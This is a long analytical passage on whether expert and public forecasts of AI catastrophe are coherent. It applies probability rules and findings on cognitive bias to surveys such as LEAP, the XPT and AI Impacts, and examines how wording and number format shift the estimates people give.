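where *a* is the share who would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and *b* the share who would choose it anyway. With a share of 23%, the probability of rapid progress is 23% if the panel is unanimous and right, 4% if *a* is 90% and *b* is 20%, and 33% if *a* is 60% and *b* is 5%. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10% with rapid progress and averages 4% otherwise. The overall risk is then 4.3% if rapid progress has a 4% chance, and 6.0% if it has a 33% chance. The missing estimate for moderate progress makes a bigger difference, since it can move the result anywhere from 3.8% to 7.8%.

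Bouchard's other objection, which could affect the test more, is that none of the three scenarios describes a future in which progress largely stops. Even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, including AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and household robots that can load a dishwasher. The report's author replied that each scenario covers any future it matches best, so "slow" includes stagnation. This makes the options cover every case when people vote on them. But a panellist who later estimates the risk of catastrophe with slow progress may picture the scenario as described, not a world in which AI stays as it was in 2025. If stagnation is safer than the described scenario, the overall risk could coherently be below the 2% given for slow progress. Likewise, if progress far beyond the rapid scenario is possible and more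 dangerous, the overall risk could coherently exceed 10%.

The fix is to ask the same people for everything at once. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did this for economic growth, employment and inequality. Economists and others gave overall forecasts, forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress, and a probability for each scenario. Here the answers really were probabilities, although they still referred to which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match. Economists gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. (With these weights, LEAP's medians would imply an overall risk of catastrophe between 3.1% and 6.9%.)

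The researchers then checked whether each person's probabilities added up to one and whether their conditional forecasts were compatible with their overall forecast. They let people who failed a check revise their answers. If someone didn't respond, the researchers removed the forecasts that failed certain checks and kept others. The revisions made little difference to the group results, which is some evidence that incoherent individual forecasts don't necessarily distort an aggregate.

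For a quantity such as growth, a person's median forecast doesn't have to be the weighted average of their medians for the three scenarios, but it must lie between the lowest and the highest. The median economist expected annual growth around 2050 of 2.5% overall and 3.5% with rapid progress, so the published overall forecast is below the upper limit. Nobody appears to have published a comparable set of answers about AI catastrophe.

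### Pairs of estimates from named people

There seems to be no documented case of a well-known individual publishing overall and conditional estimates of AI catastrophe that contradict each other and cover the same event and deadline. Several people have published pairs that look contradictory but refer to different events or deadlines.

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2024 that he personally put the existential risk above 50%, but that 10–20% was more plausible once he took other people's opinions into account. The lower figure is closer to an average of viewpoints than a contradiction of the higher one. If his own estimate is 50%, and he thinks people who disagree with him would say about 5%, he would get 15% by giving his own estimate a weight of about 22%. A journalist who quotes only the higher figure is reporting his estimate before he adjusted it for other people's opinions.

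Paul Christiano's 2023 figures are harder to compare with one another. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in those ten years. These are different events, so the figures can differ without conflicting. The last two estimates also cover a period that begins only when such AI arrives, so turning them into a risk by 2050 or 2100 would require his probability that it arrives early enough.

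Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives an existential catastrophe from AI about a 10% chance over the next century. On the 80,000 Hours podcast that year, Ord explained this figure as about a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century, and an 80% chance that it then survives the transition in charge of its own future. The conditional risk is therefore 20%, and 50% of 20% is the book's 10%. These numbers are coherent, but Ord presented the 10% as the product of the other two, so their agreement is little evidence of what he would have said if asked for the overall risk separately.

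### Estimates over time

The cases in the law of total probability can also be the things a forecaster might learn. By 2030, for instance, new research might show that AI is easy to control, show that it is hard to control, or leave the question open. Today's estimate should be the average of the estimates the forecaster would hold after each result, weighted by how likely each result is. Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) applies this rule to people who suspect that they will become much more worried once they can see advanced AI up close. If the average of their expected future estimates is higher than their estimate today, they should be more worried now.

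Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 5% chance but thinks there is a 30% chance that, in five years, they will give it 50%. Even if every other result would reassure them completely, today's estimate should be at least 0.3 × 50% = 15%. More generally, someone at 5% can't coherently think they have more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%, or more than a 50% chance of reaching 10%. Carlsmith's rise from 5% to more than 10% within about a year was therefore quite possible for a coherent forecaster. A single upward revision doesn't prove incoherence, because people should change their minds when they learn something surprising, but a revision they could have predicted is a warning sign.

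Estimates with a fixed deadline should drift downwards as long as nothing happens. Imagine an expert who holds LEAP's medians for rapid progress, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If 2050 arrives without a catastrophe and the expert has learned nothing else, the remaining risk is 5/95, or 5.3%. This obeys the rule, because the average also includes the futures in which a catastrophe has happened and the probability has become 100%:

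0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 5.3% = 10%.

Someone who still says 10% in 2050 must have become more worried about the years that remain.

Conditional estimates also let a checker calculate some revisions in advance. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later review of the XPT, the organisers note that progress on AI benchmarks has been faster than forecasters expected. A superforecaster with the median answers from the follow-up who now gives AGI by 2070 a 60% chance should estimate the risk of extinction by 2100 at

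0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.11% = 0.64%,

almost three times the original 0.225%, even without learning anything new about how dangerous AGI is. If this person still says 0.2%, they must have come to think that AGI is safer, and it would be reasonable to ask why.

LEAP asks the same people some questions more than once, which makes it possible to look for predictable revisions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from two rounds, about nine months apart, to a question about how much AI will affect society by 2040. The answers use a scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who took part in both rounds, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more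 than one level, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

A coherent forecaster shouldn't have been able to predict that rise in their own estimate. But one rise is weak evidence of a mistake, even though 264 people took part, because they had all seen the same nine months of news. If progress in those months was surprisingly fast, all of them were right to raise their estimates. Several more rises in a row would be harder to explain as surprises and would suggest that the panel was reacting too slowly.

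The rule applies only to a person's own future estimates. Two coherent people who disagree can both expect the gap between them to shrink, because each expects new evidence to move the other's estimate closer to their own. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* estimates how much the gap between people concerned about AI and sceptics might shrink by 2030. In the median pair, the forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 were 22.7 percentage points apart. The answer to one of the most informative questions the researchers found, due in 2030, would be expected to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points.

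## Checking parts against wholes and narrow events against broad ones

Forecasters often estimate the same danger at several levels of detail. A panel might give one probability for a global catastrophe from any cause, another for one caused by AI, and a third for one caused by AI that has escaped human control. If the estimates are coherent, the probability can't rise as the event gets narrower, and a checker can test this without knowing when the forecasters expect AGI.

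Another test is to add up the probabilities of an event's parts. If extinction caused by AI has a 3% chance and extinction not caused by AI has a 2% chance, extinction must have a 5% chance, because the two cases exclude each other and cover every possibility. Published lists of causes rarely meet both conditions. Two causes can both apply, for instance when terrorists use AI to design a virus, and most lists leave something out. The totals a coherent forecaster can give depend on which of these problems a list has.

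| | The list covers every cause | The list misses some causes |
|---|---|---|
| Causes exclude each other | The sum equals the whole | The sum is at most the whole |
| Causes can overlap | The sum is at least the whole | No single cause exceeds the whole |

Most published lists belong in the bottom right corner, where addition alone proves very little. But a mismatch can still be informative, because readers can work out what a forecaster would have to believe about the overlaps or the missing causes for the numbers to fit.

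### Why people break these rules

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an imaginary woman called Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet 85% chose the second option. Tversky and Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. They thought people were judging how well each description fitted Linda, and extra detail can improve the fit even though it lowers the probability.

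Another of their experiments was much closer to a survey about AI. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982, they asked 115 people, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the average estimate for the narrower event was more than three times as high.

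People also misjudge how much a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to break a failure down into its possible causes. They gave people a fault tree for a car that won't start and asked them to divide 100 failures among the branches. With six named causes, people left an average of 7.8 failures for "all other problems". They gave a total of 39 to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Other participants got a tree without those three causes, so they should have left about 47 failures for "other", but they left only 14. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

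In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such results, called support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description brings some amount of evidence to mind, which they called its support, *s*. The judged probability of A, as opposed to B, is then

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Listing an event's parts, which is called unpacking, usually brings more evidence to mind and so raises the event's support, although the event hasn't changed. If someone's support is 1 for "an AI catastrophe" and 9 for "no AI catastrophe", they put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. If the question instead mentions misuse, accidents and loss of control, and each has a support of 0.6, the total support for catastrophe is 1.8 and the estimate rises to 17%. Unpacking the alternative lowers the estimate. If the question replaces "no AI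 catastrophe" with a list of good, neutral and mildly bad outcomes, the support for the alternative might rise to 14, which would lower the chance of catastrophe to 7%.

Tversky and Koehler tested the theory by asking Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen American death had a particular cause. The average for natural causes was 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. (The true figure was about 92%, so in this case the larger total was more accurate.)

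Researchers later found exceptions. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that unpacking can lower an estimate if the examples are unusual. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" was less likely than death from disease, presumably because the examples drew their attention away from heart disease and cancer. In 1999 Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz found that the probabilities people give to two alternatives can add up to less than 100% even when one of them has to be true. This happened with obscure questions, such as whether petrol or alcohol has the higher freezing point. If people know little about either possibility, each seems poorly supported when they consider it alone. We therefore can't predict from the psychology whether someone's estimates for different AI risks will add up to too much or too little.

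### Extinction from AI, with and without loss of control

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers contain an apparent conjunction fallacy about extinction. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. For the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to this outcome, so the second probability should not be higher than the first.

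AI Impacts assigned respondents to the different wordings at random, which would have spread worried researchers evenly across them. So even if those researchers were more likely to take part, as critics have often suggested, that can't explain why one wording got higher answers. The invitation for the 2023 round also didn't mention risk, and gave the topic as the future of AI progress. It went to about 20,000 people, everyone the team could reach who had published in six leading AI venues, and 15% responded. AI Impacts also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as the whole sample.

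Grace and colleagues give the results of both rounds, including a version with a deadline that they added in 2023.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Human inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
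| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, suggested in 2022 that the result might mean little, because different people had answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Few people choose a number between those two, so a slight shift in opinion can double the median. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave the outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. The 51.4% must be for the question about control, since the other two had medians of 5%. If ten of the 661 people who answered that question had written 5% instead of 10%, its median would also have been below 10%.

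Grace was right about the medians, but the means also differ, and they don't jump in this way. In 2022 the mean was 4.8 points higher for the question about control. Given how widely the answers varied, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in twelve. The 2023 difference was only 3.2 points, but the sample was much larger, and chance would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in a hundred. Since the 2023 survey repeated the result, the wording probably did raise people's answers.

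The conjunction fallacy is a plausible reason. Losing control of AI is the best-known story about how it could destroy humanity, and mentioning it may make the outcome easier to imagine. The version with a deadline fits this explanation. Adding "within 100 years" also narrows the event but doesn't describe how it would happen, and the mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%, as it should.

Some respondents may instead have misread the question about control as a conditional one about how likely extinction is if humans can't control advanced AI. A coherent person could give a much higher answer to that. If one respondent in ten misread the question this way and answered 32 points higher as a result, that would account for the whole difference in 2023. Testing this would require asking the same people both questions, then asking anyone who rated the narrower event higher to explain why.

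AI Impacts relies on coherence when it combines the three wordings. It argues that if some researchers see at least a 5% risk within 100 years, and others see at least a 5% risk from a more specific version of the problem, then the group must see at least a 5% risk overall. But by the same reasoning, a 10% risk from loss of control implies at least a 10% risk from AI advances in general, and the researchers asked about AI advances in general gave a median of 5%. "At least 5%" is still a fair summary of the medians because it holds for every wording.

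The outcome in all three questions includes disempowerment, so the 5% is not a fair summary of views on extinction alone. A coherent respondent's answer is an upper limit on the probability they give to extinction. Grace suspects that many researchers worry more about other outcomes than about everyone dying, so a headline that calls the 5% a "risk of extinction" may overstate that risk.

### A larger conflict in the same survey

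Nearly every respondent in 2023 also answered a broader question about the long-run impact on humanity of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were asked to assume that such machines will exist at some point and to divide 100% among several kinds of impact, ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

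Extinction and permanent disempowerment are both extremely bad, and assuming that such powerful machines will exist should, if anything, raise the risk. The answers for "extremely bad" should therefore be at least as high as those in the table. The median was 5%, which looks consistent, and Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the different questions as close. But the mean was only 9.0%, compared with 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances. This gap of about seven points is more than twice the gap between the two wordings about extinction in that year, and far too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size.

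Support theory could explain the gap. Someone asked only about extinction compares it with a vague alternative, that extinction doesn't happen. The broader question listed the alternatives, including several good outcomes, so respondents had to divide their probability among all of them. Respondents may also have disagreed about what counts as extremely bad. A researcher who expects AI to take over and run the world well might count this as disempowerment but not as a bad outcome. The two questions are therefore not perfectly nested, although it would take many such researchers to explain a gap this large.

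### Causes of extinction in the XPT

Support theory suggests that people's estimates for separate causes should add up to more than their estimate for the whole. In the XPT, the superforecasters' estimates did the opposite. Their medians for 2100, as Hadshar reports them, were:

| Cause | Extinction | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 0.8% |
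| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Non-anthropogenic causes, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| *Sum of the causes* | *0.47%* | *7.98%* |
| Any cause, as a separate question | 1% | 9.05% |

The sum is nearly nine-tenths of the separate estimate for any cause for global catastrophe, but less than half for extinction. The extinction estimates for 2050 have a similar mismatch. The medians for AI, nuclear weapons and non-anthropogenic causes add up to 0.04%, compared with 0.3% for any cause. The organisers didn't ask about pathogens by 2050, but that risk can't exceed the 0.012% for 2100, which is much too small to explain the difference.

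Overlap between the listed causes can't explain the gap, because it would make the gap larger. If a rogue AI used a virus to kill everyone, the extinction could count under both AI and engineered pathogens, so adding the causes' probabilities would count it twice. The chance of extinction from at least one listed cause would then be less than 0.47%.

Causes missing from the list can explain the gap, because a coherent total may exceed the sum of an incomplete list. Those causes would have to add up to a 0.53% risk of extinction, which is more than the risk from AI. This isn't absurd in itself. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, listed everything they could think of that might kill more than a million people in any one year of the next decade, from war to vacuum decay. Unlike the people with the pruned fault tree, they still gave a large probability to causes they hadn't listed. They put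 it at 21%, almost as high as war (23%) or a natural pandemic (22%).

The two columns are harder to believe together. The missing causes would carry a 1.07% risk of global catastrophe and a 0.53% risk of extinction, so about half of the catastrophes they cause would wipe out humanity. That share is 18% for AI, about 2% for nuclear weapons, and less than 1% for pathogens. It would be possible but surprising for a superforecaster who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% to think that an unknown future technology is deadlier than anything on the list.

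The gap may come largely from the use of medians. Suppose three forecasters each fear a different cause. One gives AI a 1% chance of causing extinction and gives nuclear weapons and pathogens 0.1% each, another gives the 1% to nuclear weapons, and the third gives it to pathogens. If the causes are mutually exclusive, each forecaster's total is 1.2%. The median for each cause is 0.1%, so the medians add up to 0.3%. Each forecaster is coherent, but a table of medians would show a total four times the sum of its parts. Something similar is likely whenever estimates are very skewed, as the XPT's estimates of extinction were. The figures for pathogens also come from a separate survey after the tournament, which most but not all of the participants answered. Rounding could add to the gap, since 1% is a natural answer for anyone who thinks extinction is very unlikely.

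Some individuals may still have given totals that were too high for their own lists of causes. The tournament's teams wrote down many practical objections to extinction by AI, such as the extreme difficulty of the logistics and the millions of people who live in remote places. A forecaster who considers one cause at a time can find an objection like these to each. A question about extinction from any cause doesn't prompt a specific objection, so the total may stay higher, much as in the experiments with obscure questions. We would need the individual answers, not just the medians, to tell whether this happened.

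AI's apparent share of extinction risk depends heavily on which total is used. The superforecasters' estimate for AI is 81% of the sum of their estimates for individual causes, but 38% of their estimate for extinction from any cause.

LEAP's ninth wave handled this better, because the Forecasting Research Institute divided each respondent's estimate of catastrophe from AI by the same person's estimate of catastrophe from any cause before taking the median. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The medians also give a rough estimate of the risk from catastrophes without AI. With rapid progress, 10% for AI and 15% for any cause leave 5%. With slow progress, 2% for AI and a share of 30% imply a total of about 6.7%, which leaves 4.7%. A forecaster with these answers would think that faster AI progress raises the risk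 from AI but hardly changes the risk from everything else. That is coherent, although some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it.

### Twenty-four overlapping risks

Adding up causes is riskier when the list is long. The longest recent list comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

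The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk in their area of expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable harm of another kind, such as the global collapse of democracy. Assuming governments and companies add no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10% of reaching that level by late 2030.

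It is tempting to conclude that at least one of these catastrophes is nearly certain, because eighteen times 10% is 180%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the risks must overlap, and the answer depends on how much. Treat each of the 18 as exactly 10%. If they all happen together or not at all, the chance of at least one is 10%. If they are independent, it is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%.

The actual averages move both figures up. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks were close behind at 21.0%. A catastrophe of any kind must be at least as probable as the likeliest single one, so the minimum is 21.5%. If all 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be more than 90%. (Independence isn't the upper limit, either. If one catastrophe made the others less likely, for example by leading to a ban on AI, the figure could be higher still.)

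Saeri and colleagues warn readers against this mistake. They did not ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe happens, and they say that the outcomes are probably correlated. Going by their definitions, the correlation seems very strong. If criminals used a new AI model to make a biological weapon, the deaths would count under weapons and cyberattacks, and also under dangerous capabilities. They could count again under competition between developers, if the company had rushed the model's release to beat a rival, and under governance failure, if regulators should have stopped it. The last two are causes of harm rather than separate kinds of harm.

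The study is inconsistent about whether its risk categories overlap. In the supplement, the team says it chose the list partly because the categories were designed to be mutually exclusive, so that experts could rate clearly distinct risks. But in a footnote to the main text, it says that two of the highest-rated categories overlap in practice. The list was originally made to sort descriptions of risks from other documents, and a description can be put in a single category even if the event it describes belongs in several.

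Samotsvety avoided this confusion by stating that an event counts in every category it fits, so a biological weapon invented by AI and used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. The forecasters also treated world war (12%) as a kind of war (23%) and correctly gave it the lower probability. Their probabilities add up to about 85%, leaving out world war and a US civil war, which are already part of war. Because the categories can overlap, the chance that at least one of these catastrophes kills a million people in a year could still be as low as 23%. It would be 61% if the categories were independent.

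Another problem is that different experts rated different risks. Only 34 of the Delphi panellists named environmental harm as an area of expertise, while 163 named lack of transparency. If specialists tend to worry most about their own subject, the list combines the highest estimates from several groups, and perhaps no panellist believes all of them.

### Comparing the Delphi study with LEAP

In the same 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel about a smaller disaster, an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the general public. If such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. For experts, this implies about a 15% chance by 2031 and 31%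 by 2035, though multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate.

These figures are useful for comparison because LEAP's event should have a lower threshold than most of the others. The table lists estimates for roughly the same period, starting with the most extreme event.

| Event | Who estimated it | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | By 2030 | 1% |
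| AI kills more than a million people in one year | Samotsvety | Ten years | 10% |
| Dangerous AI capabilities cause a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Delphi experts | By late 2030 | 21.5% |
| AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event | LEAP experts | By 2031 | About 15% |

The probabilities rise down the table, as they should, until the last row. Anything that kills a million people also kills 50, and the financial thresholds are the same. If one person gave the last two estimates, at least six percentage points of the 21.5% would have to come from catastrophes that don't meet LEAP's definition.

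That is possible, because the Delphi study counted ten kinds of harm. According to MIT FutureTech, the MIT group behind the study, experts were to use the highest level reached by any kind of harm. A global loss of privacy would therefore count as catastrophic even if nobody died or lost money. Financial losses could also build up gradually from millions of small frauds, whereas LEAP's question was about a single event. Concentration of power and false information could easily reach the top level in one of these ways. Dangerous capabilities, which the study defines by their potential to cause mass harm, would do so less naturally.

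The panels' views probably differ as well. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts. The comparison therefore doesn't show that anyone is incoherent, but it counts against the highest estimate that could be drawn from the Delphi results, which treats the 24 risks as close to independent. If they were, the Delphi experts would be more than 90% sure of a catastrophe by 2030, while LEAP's experts give only about 15% to an event that could involve as few as 50 deaths. The Delphi team could find out what its panel believes by asking each expert how likely at least one of the 24 risks is to become catastrophic.

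## Asking the same question in different words and number formats

A 5% chance of dying from a treatment is the same as a 1 in 20 chance, so a coherent patient should be equally willing to take the treatment however the doctor describes the risk. Likewise, a forecaster should give the same probability to two questions that describe the same AI catastrophe.

A researcher can test whether wording changes people's estimates without knowing the true risk. Suppose the researcher splits 1,000 people at random, asks half of them for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and asks the rest for the chance that it won't. The first group's median answer is 5%. The second group's is 99%, which implies a 1% chance of extinction. Because the split was random, the two groups should hold much the same views, so a gap this large means that the wording changed some people's answers. The researcher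 can safely compare the medians because they are the same statistic for the same event in two samples from one population.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The most extreme known case comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. The institute asked 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, some of the tournament's questions, according to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. Their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then surveyed the same group again, but this time it gave them ten examples of events with known probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in a "1 in X" chance.

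| Median answer | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, in percent | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, in percent | 6% | 3% |
| Graduates, in percent | 5% | 2% |
| Graduates, as "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median graduate had earlier given human extinction a 5% probability, but now rated it less likely than a random newborn becoming president.

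The estimates for extinction and for AI fell by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. In log-odds the differences are 13.6 and 13.3, about five times the average gap between direct estimates and products in Froolow's survey. At least one of the two medians for extinction must be wrong by a factor of more than 800, whatever the true risk is. With a world population of eight billion, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while 1 in 30 million means about 270.

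The graduates' estimates of extinction risk, both from AI and from any cause, were inconsistent between the two formats, but checking parts against wholes would not have revealed this. In both formats, they rated extinction caused by AI as less likely than extinction from any cause, and AI's apparent share of the risk hardly changed (40% in one format, 50% in the other).

### The format or the examples

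The follow-up changed both the format and the information people had, so nobody can tell which change lowered the estimates. Some people may also have lowered their estimates because they took being asked again as a hint that their earlier answers were too high.

To separate the effect of the format from that of the examples, a researcher would need four randomly chosen groups, each asked only once. Two groups would see no examples, with one answering in percent and the other as "1 in X". The other two would use the same formats but also see the ten examples, with lightning written as 0.0003% for the group answering in percent. Both groups that see the examples will give tiny probabilities if the examples are responsible, and both "1 in X" groups will if the format is responsible. The two changes might also have little effect separately and a large one together.

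The range of the examples needs testing too. A list that runs from a coin toss down to a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident would still help people get used to the format, but it would not point them towards one in a million. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, described a similar test in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, several people simply chose the lowest number left. Karger suggested that these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they are just trying to say that the risk is very low, "1 in 10 million" means "as unlikely as anything on your list", and it would be a mistake to use it as a number in a cost-benefit analysis.

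The number format itself probably affects people's answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%, because the percentages would need decimals. But it advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, since some readers think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who makes this mistake could write a larger X to express more worry. Asking for a number out of a fixed total, such as 10 million, would avoid this.

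Percentages also distort people's answers, because they make 1% look like the smallest answer possible. As an example, Karger recalled that a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, and that she said she had to be an optimist and gave about 15%. Few people would consider a 15% chance of dying in an operation optimistic.

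### Whether experts would shift as much

When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected smaller shifts in both groups than in the public, because most of the experts had already formed a view of the risks before the tournament and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities.

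A critic agreed that the effect would be smaller but pointed out that it could be far smaller and still matter. In the critic's example, superforecasters' estimates would fall by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI would then be about 1 in 260,000 among superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 among experts, and the well-known disagreement between the two groups would almost disappear.

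Good Judgment's superforecasters gave figures such as 0.04% and 0.000009% without any list of examples, so at least some of them don't treat 1% as the smallest possible answer. But knowing a subject well doesn't make a person comfortable with probability scales. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get thousands of probabilities about oesophageal cancer from medical specialists, who had to mark their answers on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They disliked having so few reference points, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. Thinking in frequencies didn't solve the problem, because the cancer is so rare in the Netherlands that they struggled to picture a hundred patients with the same characteristics.

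AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that its survey respondents mean something much smaller when they write 5%. A researcher who believes 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which would be an odd way to express a tiny number. If reflection led people to tiny numbers, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines should give lower answers than the rest, but they give similar or slightly higher ones.

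The last argument is the strongest, because it uses evidence about AI researchers. The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the graduates' median was also 5%, and many of them must later have written something like 1 in a million. A median of 5% does suggest that they weren't rounding up a tiny number they already had in mind. They probably had no definite number and took their sense of scale from the question. AI Impacts also points out that nobody appears to have replicated the institute's result, and that even if it holds up, the lower answers aren't necessarily more reliable.

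### Research on eliciting small probabilities

Soon after the tournament, the institute set out plans to study the problem. Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. Asking about a rare event can therefore change the belief being measured.

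The plan is to test whether forecasters contradict themselves about very rare events, for instance by giving a lower probability for ten years than for one, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true probability because they built the simulation. The institute also planned to borrow a method from the study of perception, in which people compare a risk with a known one, such as lightning, and say only whether it is higher or lower.

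Readers of the post suggested other formats. One suggestion was to ask people first for a rough range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then for a more exact number within it. Grilo proposed asking about a range of death tolls. The XPT asked about the death of 10% of humanity and about a fall to below 5,000 people (the death of 99.99994%), but about nothing in between. Grilo suspected that many people who answered the extinction question were picturing a death toll closer to 99%, which would leave 80 million survivors.

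In the 2024 interview, Karger described an experiment his collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading on low and middling probabilities. Early results showed that some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. The team had forecasts from only a few hundred people then, and Karger didn't know whether the finding would last or which format would be best.

He demonstrated the idea on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The answer is about 1 in 50,000, so a single example reduced her error from a factor of at least 20 to 1.4. The graduates' estimates had fallen but hers rose, so examples don't always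 push answers down.

Karger cautioned that one lucky guess proves little. Rodriguez also knew something about both risks and could compare them, whereas nobody has records of past extinctions caused by AI. Karger hopes to work up to such cases through questions that past data can only partly answer, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now.

### When machines can do everything

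Wording also affects when people expect advanced AI to arrive. Grace and colleagues asked randomly chosen respondents about one of two milestones. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor arrives when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. For both milestones, they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

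| Year by which the chance reaches 50% | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. Full automation (every occupation) should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence (every task), but the respondents put it decades later. A year of news that included the release of GPT-4 brought the date for every task forward by 13 years, a much smaller difference than the wording made.

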